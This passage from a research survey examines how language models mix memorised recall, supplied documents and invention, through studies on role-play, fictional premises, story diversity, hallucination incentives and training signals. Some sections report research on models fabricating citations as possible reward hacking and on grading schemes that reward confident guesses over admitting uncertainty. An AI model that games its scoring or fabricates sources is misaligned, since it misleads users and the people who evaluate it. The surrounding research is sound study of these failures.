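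People showed the reverse pattern, solving 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered riddles. But the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the comparison does not show whether people who had memorised the original would do better than the models.

Memory may also lead a model to treat a deliberate change as a mistake. *Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026), a test on Italian proverbs, offered four false endings and a fifth option, "None of the other answers". The prompt had to state that the endings contained no typing errors, because models often assumed that the user had made one.

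### Reciting in order to answer

Recitation can also be a step towards recall. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) has a model write out a relevant passage from memory, with no outside document, before it answers a question. In effect, this splits recall into two steps: reciting a passage and then basing the answer on it. The method gave promising results with three models on three sets of questions, and reciting several different passages improved them further.

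The method's weakness is that the model supplies its own evidence. If the model invents the passage, as models did with lines of Hafez, its answer may agree with a source that does not exist. The method also cannot add information newer than the training data.

A simpler approach is to name a source in the request. *According to* (2023) added phrases such as "Answer according to Wikipedia" to questions and measured the answers' QUIP-Score against Wikipedia. The phrase raised the score of OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 by around 15%, and instructions not to draw on Wikipedia generally lowered scores. The wording therefore acts as a weak mode signal. Even with the phrase, ChatGPT scored between 26.5 and 34.3 on four sets of questions, so at least 65% of the 25-character runs in its answers did not occur in Wikipedia. The score also counts matching runs from articles on the wrong subject. *Verifiable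 by Design* went further and trained models to quote from their training data, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues did under "Copying: No".

### Filters and court rulings

A developer can also check the model's output for copied text without changing the model. Aerni and colleagues found that the API for Gemini 1.5 sometimes returned an error labelled "RECITATION" instead of an answer, and that OpenAI's models occasionally stopped mid-sentence. They note that such mechanisms do not catch every copy. A filter that only compares texts also treats requested and unrequested copies alike, so it could block a poem that is long out of copyright even when the user asked for it.

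According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court ruled in a case brought by GEMA, a music-rights society, that both the text a model outputs and the text memorised in its weights can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote. The judges in two American cases found that training can be fair use, within limits, and noted that the writers had not shown that the models could output substantial copies of their books.

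*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* warns that people making legal claims often cite research on memorisation without checking whether their own evidence follows a valid procedure. The choice of book also matters, because models memorise some books far more than others. Cooper and colleagues tested *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta with other writers in one of the American cases. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter*, had memorised less than 0.4% of Kadrey's novel.

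## Experiments on fiction and invented content

When a model reciting Hafez makes up a line because it has no more verse memorized, it has failed at the task, but the same line might work well in a pastiche. A model that both answers questions and writes stories therefore should not later present material from a story as fact, or let real-world knowledge or habit override what a story sets up.

Models learn fiction and factual prose in the same training. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) used BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words, to study what novels contribute. They trained one copy on Wikipedia alone and another on three parts Wikipedia to one part novels, using two billion words for each. On unseen novels, the mixed copy correctly guessed 66% of the hidden words and the Wikipedia copy 54%. On unseen Wikipedia articles, the mixed copy guessed 63%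 and the Wikipedia copy 65%. Even that small loss may be because the mixed copy was trained on less Wikipedia text. BERT is tiny by current standards, but the result suggests that a network can learn the language of novels without getting much worse at encyclopaedic prose.

Models can also label things as real or fictional when asked. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, prompts such as "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is" and recorded the probability of "real" as the next word. They subtracted the average for 24 fictional things from the average for 24 real ones, so a perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.992 with famous fictions and 0.938 with names it could not have seen before, such as the Ondari River. Further training on documents that presented a false claim as true lowered both scores. The experiments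 below test whether this ability affects what models write when nobody asks them whether something is real.

### What carries over from a story or a role-play

An informal 2023 test gave an early sign that creative writing can affect later answers. The researchers put a first-person story into the conversation, then asked OpenAI models whether they agreed with statements of duty-based ethics. The stories made GPT-3.5 more likely to agree and an older model less likely. Poems, satires and opinion pieces also made GPT-3.5 more likely to agree, so its shift was not specific to fiction.

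Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for such effects inside the model. They wrote yes/no questions with known answers, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They gave each question to Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the numbers in the model's internal state as it processed that last word. They then fitted a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts whether the answer is factual from a weighted sum of these numbers.

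Their main measure, the margin, is the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one, summed over all the questions. The margin is positive if the probe still scores the factual answers higher overall, and negative if it now scores the non-factual ones higher.

The first version of the probe failed an easy test. When the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it two wrongly answered examples, the margin turned negative even for basic science. The probe had perhaps learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one. The researchers therefore refitted it with opposite-day questions included, so that it had to find a signal that still tracked the facts when the expected answers changed.

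The improved probe still reversed during role-play. The researchers replayed two written conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, in some Indian traditions) and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin stayed about the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. The model's answers changed in the same way. Its accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 77.8% with an empty prompt to zero after the chakra conversation, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%.

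In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's state adapts to the role it is playing while its underlying knowledge stays the same. This seems right, since a real change in knowledge would be unlikely to reverse with each new speaker.

Stories moved the margin far less than the role-play conversations did. In two further conversations, the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's turn contained one. The margin barely moved after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after one about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious.

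Lampinen and colleagues suggest that a story makes the pretence explicit, while a conversation gives the model a role to play. Their stories and conversations differ in both respects, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. The shift was larger after the story about Gemma's namesake, so it may also matter whether the claims are about the model itself.

"Write a story about a machine that thinks it is a god" is therefore a better way for a user to ask for invention than "pretend to be a god". Both produce invention, but the story is less likely to affect later answers on the same subject. This advice is based on only two stories and one model. Model size may also matter, because the role-play effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. Steering is also risky, because edits to the model's state sometimes had opposite effects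 at different points in a conversation.

### Evidence that role-play changes little inside the model

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) found much less internal change. The researchers had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical personas and tested false statements that each persona would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light, which Darwin likely believed. When only instructed to play the part, the model identified itself as the persona every time, but its probe scores for the persona's false beliefs stayed close to those for other false statements on the same topics.

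Training the model on 300 in-character answers per persona moved the scores for these beliefs by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones. When the user objected that many experts disagreed, the trained model defended the persona's belief only 14% of the time. It often backed down while staying in character, as we would expect from a model that plays a part while still distinguishing true statements from false ones.

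Lampinen and colleagues read the model's state at its own answer, whereas Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of a statement in the user's turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly changed when they put the statements in the model's turn. The subject may matter more, because physics textbooks contain a settled answer about whether there is an aether, while training data contain no comparable answer about whether Gemma is conscious. This would not explain the chakra result, however. The long conversations may also have had a stronger effect than a single instruction.

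Probes are also imperfect. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that common linear classifiers do not find reliable directions for truth. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), false facts supplied in a prompt resembled true ones under ordinary probes, but stricter probes still distinguished most of them. A reversed margin therefore does not prove that the model no longer distinguishes fact from pretence.

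Asking whether a statement is true or false may also be the wrong question for fiction. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) treats statements about fictional cities and drugs as neither true nor false, and a probe with only those two categories has no label for them.

### Answering questions about things that do not exist

A model can also mistake another model's invention for fact. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 13 models from four developers. One model wrote a hard multiple-choice question about a made-up concept, which the prompt told it to treat as real, and marked one of the four options as correct. A second model then received the question in a new session, with the options shuffled. One question asked which celestial event heralds the return of the Enlightened Sage Paulasha in the Zorban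 faith.

The Zorban faith is invented, so guessing should succeed 25% of the time. Across 17 academic subjects, the models picked the marked answer in 54% of the questions they answered. In a second version, the first model wrote a textbook paragraph about its concept before writing the question. The success rate rose to 86%, even though the second model never saw the paragraph.

Some of this comes from the way models write tests. In the second version, most of the question-writing models made the marked answer the longest option in more than half of their questions. Answer length alone can't explain the 86%, and the three researchers did much worse than the models when they guessed the answers to 340 questions. Most models from before ChatGPT scored at or near chance, while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did as well before chat training as after it. Zhou and colleagues therefore suspect that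 the shared habits come from pretraining data.

The best answer to such a question is that the concept does not exist. Models chose this answer, added as a fifth option, far less often than they detected the invention when the researchers asked outright whether a paragraph described a real concept. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a paragraph gives more clues than a question, but it suggests that a model can recognise an invention when asked and still answer other questions as if recalling a real concept.

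The prompt encouraged this error by asking for only a letter. Some models still avoided it at times. Claude 3 Opus answered 87% of the questions written with a paragraph but only 44% of those written without one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

### Keeping an invented world consistent

Fiction also requires a model to accept a premise that contradicts what it learned and to keep to it. Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, reasoned that a model needs a stable picture of the world before an author can change parts of it. They put 885 statements to nine models. The statements were facts, conspiracy theories, controversies, misconceptions, stereotypes and fictions, and the models faced five questions about each one:

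- Is this true?
- Is this true in the real world?
- As someone who prefers well-reasoned arguments, do you think it is true?
- I believe it is true. Am I right?
- I believe it is false. Am I right?

A consistent model should give the same answer to the first four and the opposite answer to the last. Khatun and Brown read the replies and looked for patterns, without computing scores. They judged only GPT-4 Turbo and the small open model Zephyr 7B reasonably stable. Mistral 7B confirmed a claim about Canadian butter when asked whether it was true, but rejected it when the user claimed to believe it. GPT-3 agreed with one user that affirmative action is necessary and with another that it is not.

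This is weak evidence about fiction. A model that agrees with both users may have been trained to please them, and a novelist with inconsistent opinions on affirmative action can still write a consistent novel. The questions are also about the real world, so they don't test whether a model can keep track of the rules of an invented one.

The second part of the study comes closer. Khatun and Brown gave four models 20 false or fictional statements and asked for a short story in which each statement was true. For the fictional statements, all four models wrote the same kind of plot. For example, nobody believes in unicorns until someone goes deep into the jungle and finds one. No story took place in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary animals. A Mistral model sometimes left the statement false and had one character believe it, which clearly doesn't follow the request.

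The discovery plots do satisfy the request, and discovery is an obvious way to build a short story around a surprising statement. But in these plots the models still start from real-world knowledge, even though the user has asked for a different world. These models are from 2023. Newer models often gave a remembered trick answer to the altered riddles, which suggests that stored patterns can still override a changed premise, though a riddle has much less to keep track of than a fictional world.

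### Why generated stories resemble one another

A model's habits can limit what it invents even when no facts are involved. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) had models write ten stories for each of 100 prompts from a collection of amateur fiction. A program converted each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between stories written for the same prompt. A distance of 0 would mean the stories were identical by this measure.

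The standard versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B scored 0.125 and 0.124, compared with 0.297 for human stories written for the same prompts. Ten Llama stories covered only about two of nine genres on average. The human score is a demanding standard because different people presumably wrote those stories, while one model wrote all ten of its own.

The researchers then tried to make the stories more varied in two stages. In the first, they trained the base version of Llama, which had not been post-trained, on novels and other long fiction. They then gave it some ability to follow instructions by adding 60% of the change that post-training had made to Llama's weights. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning on groups of ten stories. A judge model identified each story's genre, tone and style, and the reward was higher when a group covered these evenly and used different names.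 Stories earned this reward only if they met a minimum standard of quality.

| Source of the stories | Average distance | Complete stories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 | 72.6 |
| Training on fiction only | 0.174 | 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.167 | 98.6 |
| Both stages | 0.226 | 98.5 |
| People | 0.297 | – |

Training on fiction alone made the stories more varied but left most of them unfinished, so both stages were needed to get varied stories with endings. The same method raised Gemma's distance from 0.124 to 0.179. Human readers rated the diversity of Llama's stories 3.9 on a five-point scale after both stages, compared with 2.8 and 3.0 for two rival training methods. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how larger models would respond.

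As the researchers restored more of the change made by post-training, the model followed prompts more reliably and its stories became more similar. This is good evidence that post-training narrows what a model invents. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos explain that post-training rewards typical, high-scoring answers.

*Shared Imagination* points to pretraining as another cause. The researchers also asked models to write questions about imaginary stories, such as what message Sarah found in an antique locket in the basement. Other models chose the answer marked correct ("a secret code") more often than chance, averaging 54% across such questions. The rate was 58% when the first model had actually written the story, which the others did not see. Both explanations can be true, because pretraining may give models a common stock of plots and post-training may make them choose the most typical ones.

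Each story may be a competent invention that does what the user asked, so only somebody who reads ten of them notices that they are nearly the same. This sameness matters most to writers who use a model to explore ideas. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cite earlier findings that a model's help can make one person's writing seem more creative while making a group's work more alike. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that raising the temperature adds only a little novelty and reduces coherence.

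### Facts inside an invented frame

Many requests need facts and invention in the same output. A historical novel may need the correct date of the Battle of Waterloo and an invented corporal who fights in it. A lively essay may need original comparisons and real citations. The word "creative" in such a request does not specify which parts the model may make up, so one mode signal for the whole output is too coarse.

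To test whether asking for creativity increases errors, an experimenter could ask a model for the same facts in a plain report and in a historical story. The experimenter should compare the share of factual claims that are wrong, because one version may contain many more claims than the other. The experiments described above did not measure this share. Lampinen and colleagues asked their questions after the story had ended, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos graded stories for coherence and completeness but did not check facts.

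The results after the sun story are mildly reassuring about later answers, but they don't show that facts within a story are reliable. A model may change a fact to suit the plot, a reason it wouldn't have in a report. A general might arrive a day early because the scene works better that way, and a reader couldn't tell whether the model had changed the date for the story or got it wrong.

### Whether hallucination and creativity share a mechanism

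People often argue that hallucination and creativity are the same process, so reducing hallucination would also reduce creativity. Next-token prediction produces both, but it also produces correct answers, so the shared mechanism alone is little evidence for this claim. The claim becomes testable if it means that a single internal setting controls both, because methods that reduce hallucination should then also make a model less creative.

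Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* and expected all three to suppress creativity. In *Chain of Verification*, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. *Decoding by Contrasting Layers* compares the network's final prediction with one from an earlier layer (a stage in its computation) and favours tokens that became more probable between the two. *Retrieval-augmented generation* adds documents from a search to the prompt.

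The researchers measured creativity in two ways. For programming problems, they calculated the share of techniques in a solution that did not appear in a set of human solutions. For stories, they measured how rarely short sequences of words repeated. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

Checking a draft made the stories of two Llama models about 5% to 8% more varied and Mistral 7B's about 2% more varied. Contrasting layers made stories less varied, by about 8% for the smaller Llama and 2% to 3% for the other two models. Retrieval, which the researchers used only for programming, had no consistent effect. None of the methods much changed the models' ability to solve the problems or satisfy the constraints on a story.

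The effects went in different directions, which is evidence against using a single setting for both. This evidence is limited, though, because Banerjee and colleagues did not measure whether the methods reduced false statements in these tasks. The effects were also small, and a story with fewer repeated phrases isn't necessarily more imaginative, since revising a draft might vary its wording without changing its ideas.

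The loss from contrasting layers does suggest some overlap. This method subtracts an early layer's prediction, and the researchers found that activity in early layers predicted creative programming solutions better than activity in later layers. When they strengthened the five layers most associated with creativity and weakened the five least associated with it, Llama and Qwen-Coder used more new techniques and solved at least as many problems.

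There is better evidence that models can represent the difference between fact and invention. Qwen3-8B separated real things from fictional ones almost perfectly. The models in *Shared Imagination* often recognised a concept as made up when asked directly, but they still answered questions about concepts they could have identified as invented. At least some hallucination therefore seems to be a failure to use this distinction, and developers could try to correct that failure without making the model worse at writing stories.

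## Training experiments with explicit mode signals

Ordinary post-training pairs a request with a good answer but does not label whether the answer was taken from a document, recalled from memory or invented. Researchers have tried adding such labels to teach models to keep these modes apart, mostly for the choice between a supplied text and parametric knowledge.

### How imitation can teach a model to make things up

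Goldberg took his argument for reinforcement learning from a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The argument concerns the imitation stage of post-training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported two of Schulman's example questions: what genre *Star Wars* is (science fiction) and what the spin-off film about Han Solo is called (*Solo*). The argument assumes that the model learned the genre in pretraining but never read about the spin-off.

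1. Developers want the model to answer from its parametric knowledge, but they don't know what that knowledge contains. Their examples therefore include answers that the model has stored and answers that it has not.
2. For the genre question, the model can reproduce the right answer by retrieving it, so training strengthens retrieval.
3. For the spin-off question, there is nothing to retrieve. The model may simply memorise this one answer, which does no harm but does not help with other questions.
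4. Alternatively, the model may learn a general habit of producing a plausible name whenever a question asks for one. It will then do the same for other questions that it cannot answer.

The same example can therefore teach one model to recall and another to invent, and its wording doesn't show which. Training a small model on ChatGPT's answers causes the same problem, because the small model has to reproduce facts it never stored. Goldberg adds that it may also learn to say "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. Grounded tasks mostly avoid this problem because the answer is in the prompt.

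In reinforcement learning, made-up answers usually score badly because they are wrong, so over time the model should do better by using its stored knowledge or declining to answer. Goldberg suggests a high score for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer.

Goldberg writes that this argument "provably holds", but his note contains no proof or experiment, and step 4 is a claim about how networks generalise that only an experiment can test. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites relevant evidence from a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on new information at first lowered its rate of hallucination and only later raised it. This only partly fits the argument, because the harm did not appear from the start.

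The further claim, that developers must use reinforcement learning, is harder to accept, because they can also teach a model to say "I don't know" by imitation. They can test which questions the model answers consistently, as *Task Matters* did, and write "I don't know" as the target answer to the rest, though this is laborious. Reinforcement learning also can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if it never says it, so Goldberg proposes starting with some imitation of such answers. Schulman had further reservations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's reward model at the time predicted which of two answers was better but not by how much, and human raters rewarded "what's convincing, what sounds right", which can include a fluent invention.

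### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination in two stages. The first is pretraining, which they show would produce errors even if the training text contained none. Their proof treats the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least roughly twice this classifier's error rate. For a birthday the model has never seen, the classifier does no better than a coin toss, so any date the model generates is almost certainly wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The result assumes that the model is *calibrated*, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things are true in the training data.

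Post-training is supposed to remove these errors, and Kalai and colleagues blame their persistence on the way developers test models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded answers this way.

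A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain.

Kalai and colleagues write that current grading keeps models in "test-taking" mode. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, which is in effect a mode signal. They call this an *open rubric* and tested it in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 4,326 short factual questions with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The models abstained more often when the penalty was higher, but not often enough. With penalties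 of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have beaten them. The stated penalty also bears only on whether to attempt an answer, not on which source to use.

One objection to this account is that public test scores are not the reward that models receive in training. Kalai and colleagues reply that scores influence which data, designs and training methods developers choose. This is plausible, but such an effect would be indirect and hard to measure.

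*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses two explanations of hallucination alongside the one from Kalai and colleagues. One is a mathematical result by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues answer that a program could avoid hallucination by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions, doing simple arithmetic and replying "I don't know" to everything else. The other is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them. This is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' explanation, but changing how tests treat abstention would not remove the raters' preference.

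*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether this kind of incentive explains fabricated references. The preregistered study used 900 questions about American case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources, and a third had no correct source. If training rewards answers for looking well sourced, post-training should increase fabrication most on questions where the incentive to fabricate is strongest.

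Fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training, but the predicted pattern did not appear. Asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models and lowered it in the three original base models, a difference of 47.8 percentage points between the two effects. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive account is possible but unproven, because ordinary instruction-following could produce the same result. A model that has learned to supply what a user requests will supply citations, whether or not it has stored any. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could separate the two explanations. The absolute rates may also be too high, because a language model judged whether each reference existed and tended to call real works fabricated when its web searches worked badly.

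### Control codes

Developers can also write the mode into the training examples. Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, did this with control codes, a technique introduced with an earlier model, CTRL. They used conversations in which one person had access to Wikipedia and marked the passage behind each reply. But people often strayed from the passage to chat. Of the 73,571 training replies, 44% used the first person, and an automatic classifier rated only 23% as following from the marked passage.

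A model that imitates these replies learns to mix information from the passage with opinions and personal anecdotes. Discarding every unsupported reply would have removed most of the data, so Rashkin and colleagues kept all the replies and labelled them as follows.

1. Score each human reply in three ways: whether it avoids words such as "I" and "my", what share of its words also occur in the passage, and whether the classifier judges that the passage implies it.
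2. Turn each score into a token. One token marks the presence or absence of the first person, another marks high, medium or low overlap, and a third marks the reply as supported or unsupported.
3. Place the tokens before the passage and the conversation, and train the model to predict the human reply in the usual way.
4. When the model is in use, there is no human reply to score, so set the tokens by hand to "no first person", "high overlap" and "supported".

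Suppose a passage explains that people bred dachshunds to hunt badgers, and the reply is "I love them, my uncle has two". The reply's tokens mark it as first-person, low-overlap and unsupported. The model still learns from the reply, but it learns to associate such replies with those tokens. In the mixture formula, the mode m is visible during training, and the developer later supplies it instead of leaving the model to infer it from the prompt.

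Rashkin and colleagues compared the codes with *resampling*, in which the program generates up to ten replies and stops at the first one that passes all three checks. The table shows, for two models of the time, the percentage of replies that the classifier labeled as following from the passage.

| Model | Neither | Resampling only | Control codes only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.2 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 93.9 |
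| T5 | 45.1 | 74.7 | 89.0 | 94.0 |

The codes worked equally well on topics that did not occur in the training conversations, where T5's rate rose from 44.9% to 89.8%. These figures overstate the method's benefit, because the same classifier labelled the training data and graded the results. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge this and rely more on human raters, who also generally found the controlled replies more faithful and objective. The overlap score can also miss contradictions. A reply that copies a sentence from the passage but drops the word "not" still overlaps with it almost completely.

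A control code can also affect more than its label describes. In a separate test, the "no first person" token alone raised T5's share of supported replies from 44.4% to 65.1%, although it refers only to pronouns. Presumably the people who avoided "I" were usually reporting facts from the passage.

The tokens could also mark unfaithful replies, but Rashkin and colleagues always chose the faithful settings when they tested the models. Their results therefore show that the tokens can push a model towards the supplied text, but not that they can push it away. Recall would need its own label, because the "unsupported" setting covers true facts from elsewhere along with opinions and invented personal details. Chen and colleagues came closer to a two-way signal for recitation, since they trained and tested both their "Copying: Yes" and "Copying: No" prompts.

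### Paired prompts that differ only in the instruction

A model cannot learn which source to use from examples in which the text and its memory agree, because either source gives the right answer. Researchers have therefore trained models on *counterfactual* texts, which contradict what the model has stored. Minder and colleagues mention two related methods. Neeman and colleagues trained models to give two answers, one from the text and one from memory, which leaves the choice to the reader. Li and colleagues trained models to ignore irrelevant texts, but gave the user no explicit way to choose the source.

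Minder and colleagues use an instruction in the prompt to set whether the model answers from the supplied text or from memory. Each item, a false text with a question, appears twice in training. The target is the text's answer under "Only listen to the context" and the remembered answer under "Ignore the context". Without this pairing, a model could learn to recognise the style of the false texts and always distrust them. Because the same text appears under both instructions, only the instruction indicates which answer to give.

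They score the results by *pair accuracy*:

pair accuracy = (items answered correctly under both instructions) / (all items)

The table shows four invented items and the answers that a model might give.

| False text | "Only listen to the context" | "Ignore the context" | Counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is London | London | Paris | Yes |
| The capital of Norway is Lima | Lima | Lima | No |
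| Nokia makes the Mac Pro | Apple | Apple | No |
| The capital of Italy is Cairo | Cairo | Milan | No |

This model is right three times out of four under the first instruction and twice out of four under the second. Its average is 62.5%, but its pair accuracy is only 25%. In general, if a model succeeds at rate *a* under one instruction and *b* under the other, its pair accuracy lies between a + b − 1 and the smaller of the two rates. If both rates are 90%, pair accuracy could therefore be as low as 80%.

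Some earlier results look worse by the same measure. In Jeripity Venkata's test, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3 always followed the document when told to, but pair accuracy could be at most 77% for GPT-5.5 and 26% for DeepSeek V3, even if we count each model's own answer as correct.

Minder and colleagues used training data containing false paragraphs that a language model had written about 23 kinds of fact, such as capital cities and the makers of products. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples, adjusting only the parts of the network that handle attention. Its pair accuracy on new items of the same kind was about 90%. Putting ten solved examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning, gave about 88%, so the training evidently taught the model very little and mostly made it use an ability it already had. Fine-tuned models from the Mistral and Gemma families did similarly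 well.

The ability generalised less well to other kinds of question, such as those requiring an extra step of reasoning. For example, the text might state that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and the question might be which country Tunis is in. The answer is France according to the text, but Tunisia from memory. The fine-tuned model lost a little accuracy on these questions, while the model with ten examples in its prompt lost much more.

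Both did far worse on arithmetic. In one item, the text redefines 5 as 9 and the question asks for (5 + 1)/2. Ignoring the text gives 3, and following it gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Minder and colleagues observe that models generally do better when they can copy the answer directly from the text. The training therefore seems to have taught the models, in part, when to copy, which is a narrower skill than reasoning from whatever the text says. Many tasks based on a supplied text need the broader skill. A contract, for example, rarely contains a sentence that answers the reader's exact question.

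The form of the signal also mattered. Besides the verbal instructions, Minder and colleagues tried a numerical one, "Context weight: 0" or "Context weight: 1". A model trained with numbers also did well with words, but a model trained with words did badly with numbers. They explain that a chat model has already practised following verbal instructions, whereas a context weight may be unfamiliar to it. The number is like a control code, which has no effect until a model is trained on it. They did not test values in between, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weight of 0.5 would balance the sources.

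This is the clearest two-way signal among these training experiments, and Minder and colleagues also traced the choice to a single direction in the model's internal state. The signal offers only two options, however, and they leave tasks that need both sources, such as criticising an opinion piece, to future work.

### What supplied texts teach without a signal

Most post-training data contain some examples with a supporting text and some without, and developers usually mix them. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, separated the two to see the effect of each. They trained two versions of each of three base models, one with relevant passages alongside the answers and one without passages. They then tested both versions on questions with supporting texts from 11 collections, one of which consists of texts that contradict common knowledge. The table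 gives the percentage of correct answers. When the text contradicts common knowledge, the text's answer counts as correct.

| Base model | All 11 sets, trained without texts | All 11 sets, trained with texts | Contradicting texts, trained without | Contradicting texts, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

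Training with texts raised scores by 5.5 points on average, and by much more where the text contradicted the model's memory, but on one set of factual questions Llama 2 fell from 69.8% to 60.2%. When Lee and colleagues withheld the texts, the versions trained with them did worse than the others, so the training improved grounding but weakened recall somewhat.

Attention measurements fit this trade-off. In the version trained with texts, the supplied passage received more attention than any other part of the input for 60.6% of the generated tokens, compared with 23.6% in the other version. The effect also carried over to images. When the researchers adapted both versions to describe pictures, the one trained with texts made fewer unsupported claims on most measures and scored 18.1 points higher on a test that penalised such claims heavily.

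To find out why recall suffered, Lee and colleagues trained further versions on false facts. Models trained with supporting passages memorised fewer of the false facts and kept more of their earlier knowledge than models trained without them. A likely reason is that a model that can copy an answer from the prompt has less need to store it.

This is relevant to Goldberg's argument. If developers add a supporting passage to an example whose answer the model has not stored, the example teaches the model to use the passage, when it might otherwise have taught it to invent an answer. Lee and colleagues did not test this directly, because they measured whether the text models' answers were correct, not how often the models made something up when they had no answer.

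The makeup of the data may also explain why post-training sometimes weakens grounding. In a 2024 study by Goyal and colleagues, models relied less on a contradicting text as post-training went on. Lee and colleagues, who cite the study, point out that the training data in such studies contained no supporting texts.

Among single models, one trained on an even mixture best balanced the two abilities. Lee and colleagues got slightly better results by keeping two specialised models and sending each question to one of them, depending on whether the prompt contained a relevant text. This approach averaged 56.7%, compared with 55.6% for a mixed model.

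That rule treats the presence of a text as the mode signal, so it fails where a signal is most needed, when a user supplies a document and asks the model to set it aside. That user would get the model trained to rely on documents. The comparison could not reveal this problem because it included no questions that supplied a text but called for an answer from memory. It also left out the contradicting texts, because answers to those questions can't be scored fairly once the text is missing. Training with texts pushes a model towards the context, so choosing between two models adds control only for users who are free to leave the document out.

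### Rewards for choosing a source

Reinforcement learning and preference training need a score for each answer, so developers have to decide in advance which standard the answer should meet. Rewarding agreement with a supplied document makes the model more likely to follow it even when it is false, while rewarding truth makes the model more likely to depart from a false document even when the user wants a faithful summary. Users can choose between these standards only if the reward also depends on an instruction.

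Zahraei and colleagues used preference training to make summaries more faithful. The preferred answer was always the faithful summary, so the training only teaches the model to rely on the document. In Chen and colleagues' training on memorised passages, an instruction controls recitation but not whether the model relies on a document or its memory.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for a related choice, whether to answer at all. The researchers rewarded correct answers, which a program could check, and gave a separate reward, which they varied in size, for "I don't know". Changing its size shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination. Moderate rewards for "I don't know" considerably reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But the developer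 fixes this balance during training, so a user who would welcome a guess cannot change it in the prompt.

The open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, let the user state a different penalty for every question, but the four models in their experiment had no special training to act on it. Training could combine the two methods by varying the penalty, stating it in each prompt and using it to score the answer.

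Training on paired prompts could similarly reward a model for choosing the right source. The model would answer the same question under both instructions and be rewarded only if both answers were right. This training would face the problem Goldberg raised, because rewarding only the correct name would encourage guessing when the model is told to ignore the text but has stored no answer. "I don't know" would therefore need some reward under that instruction.

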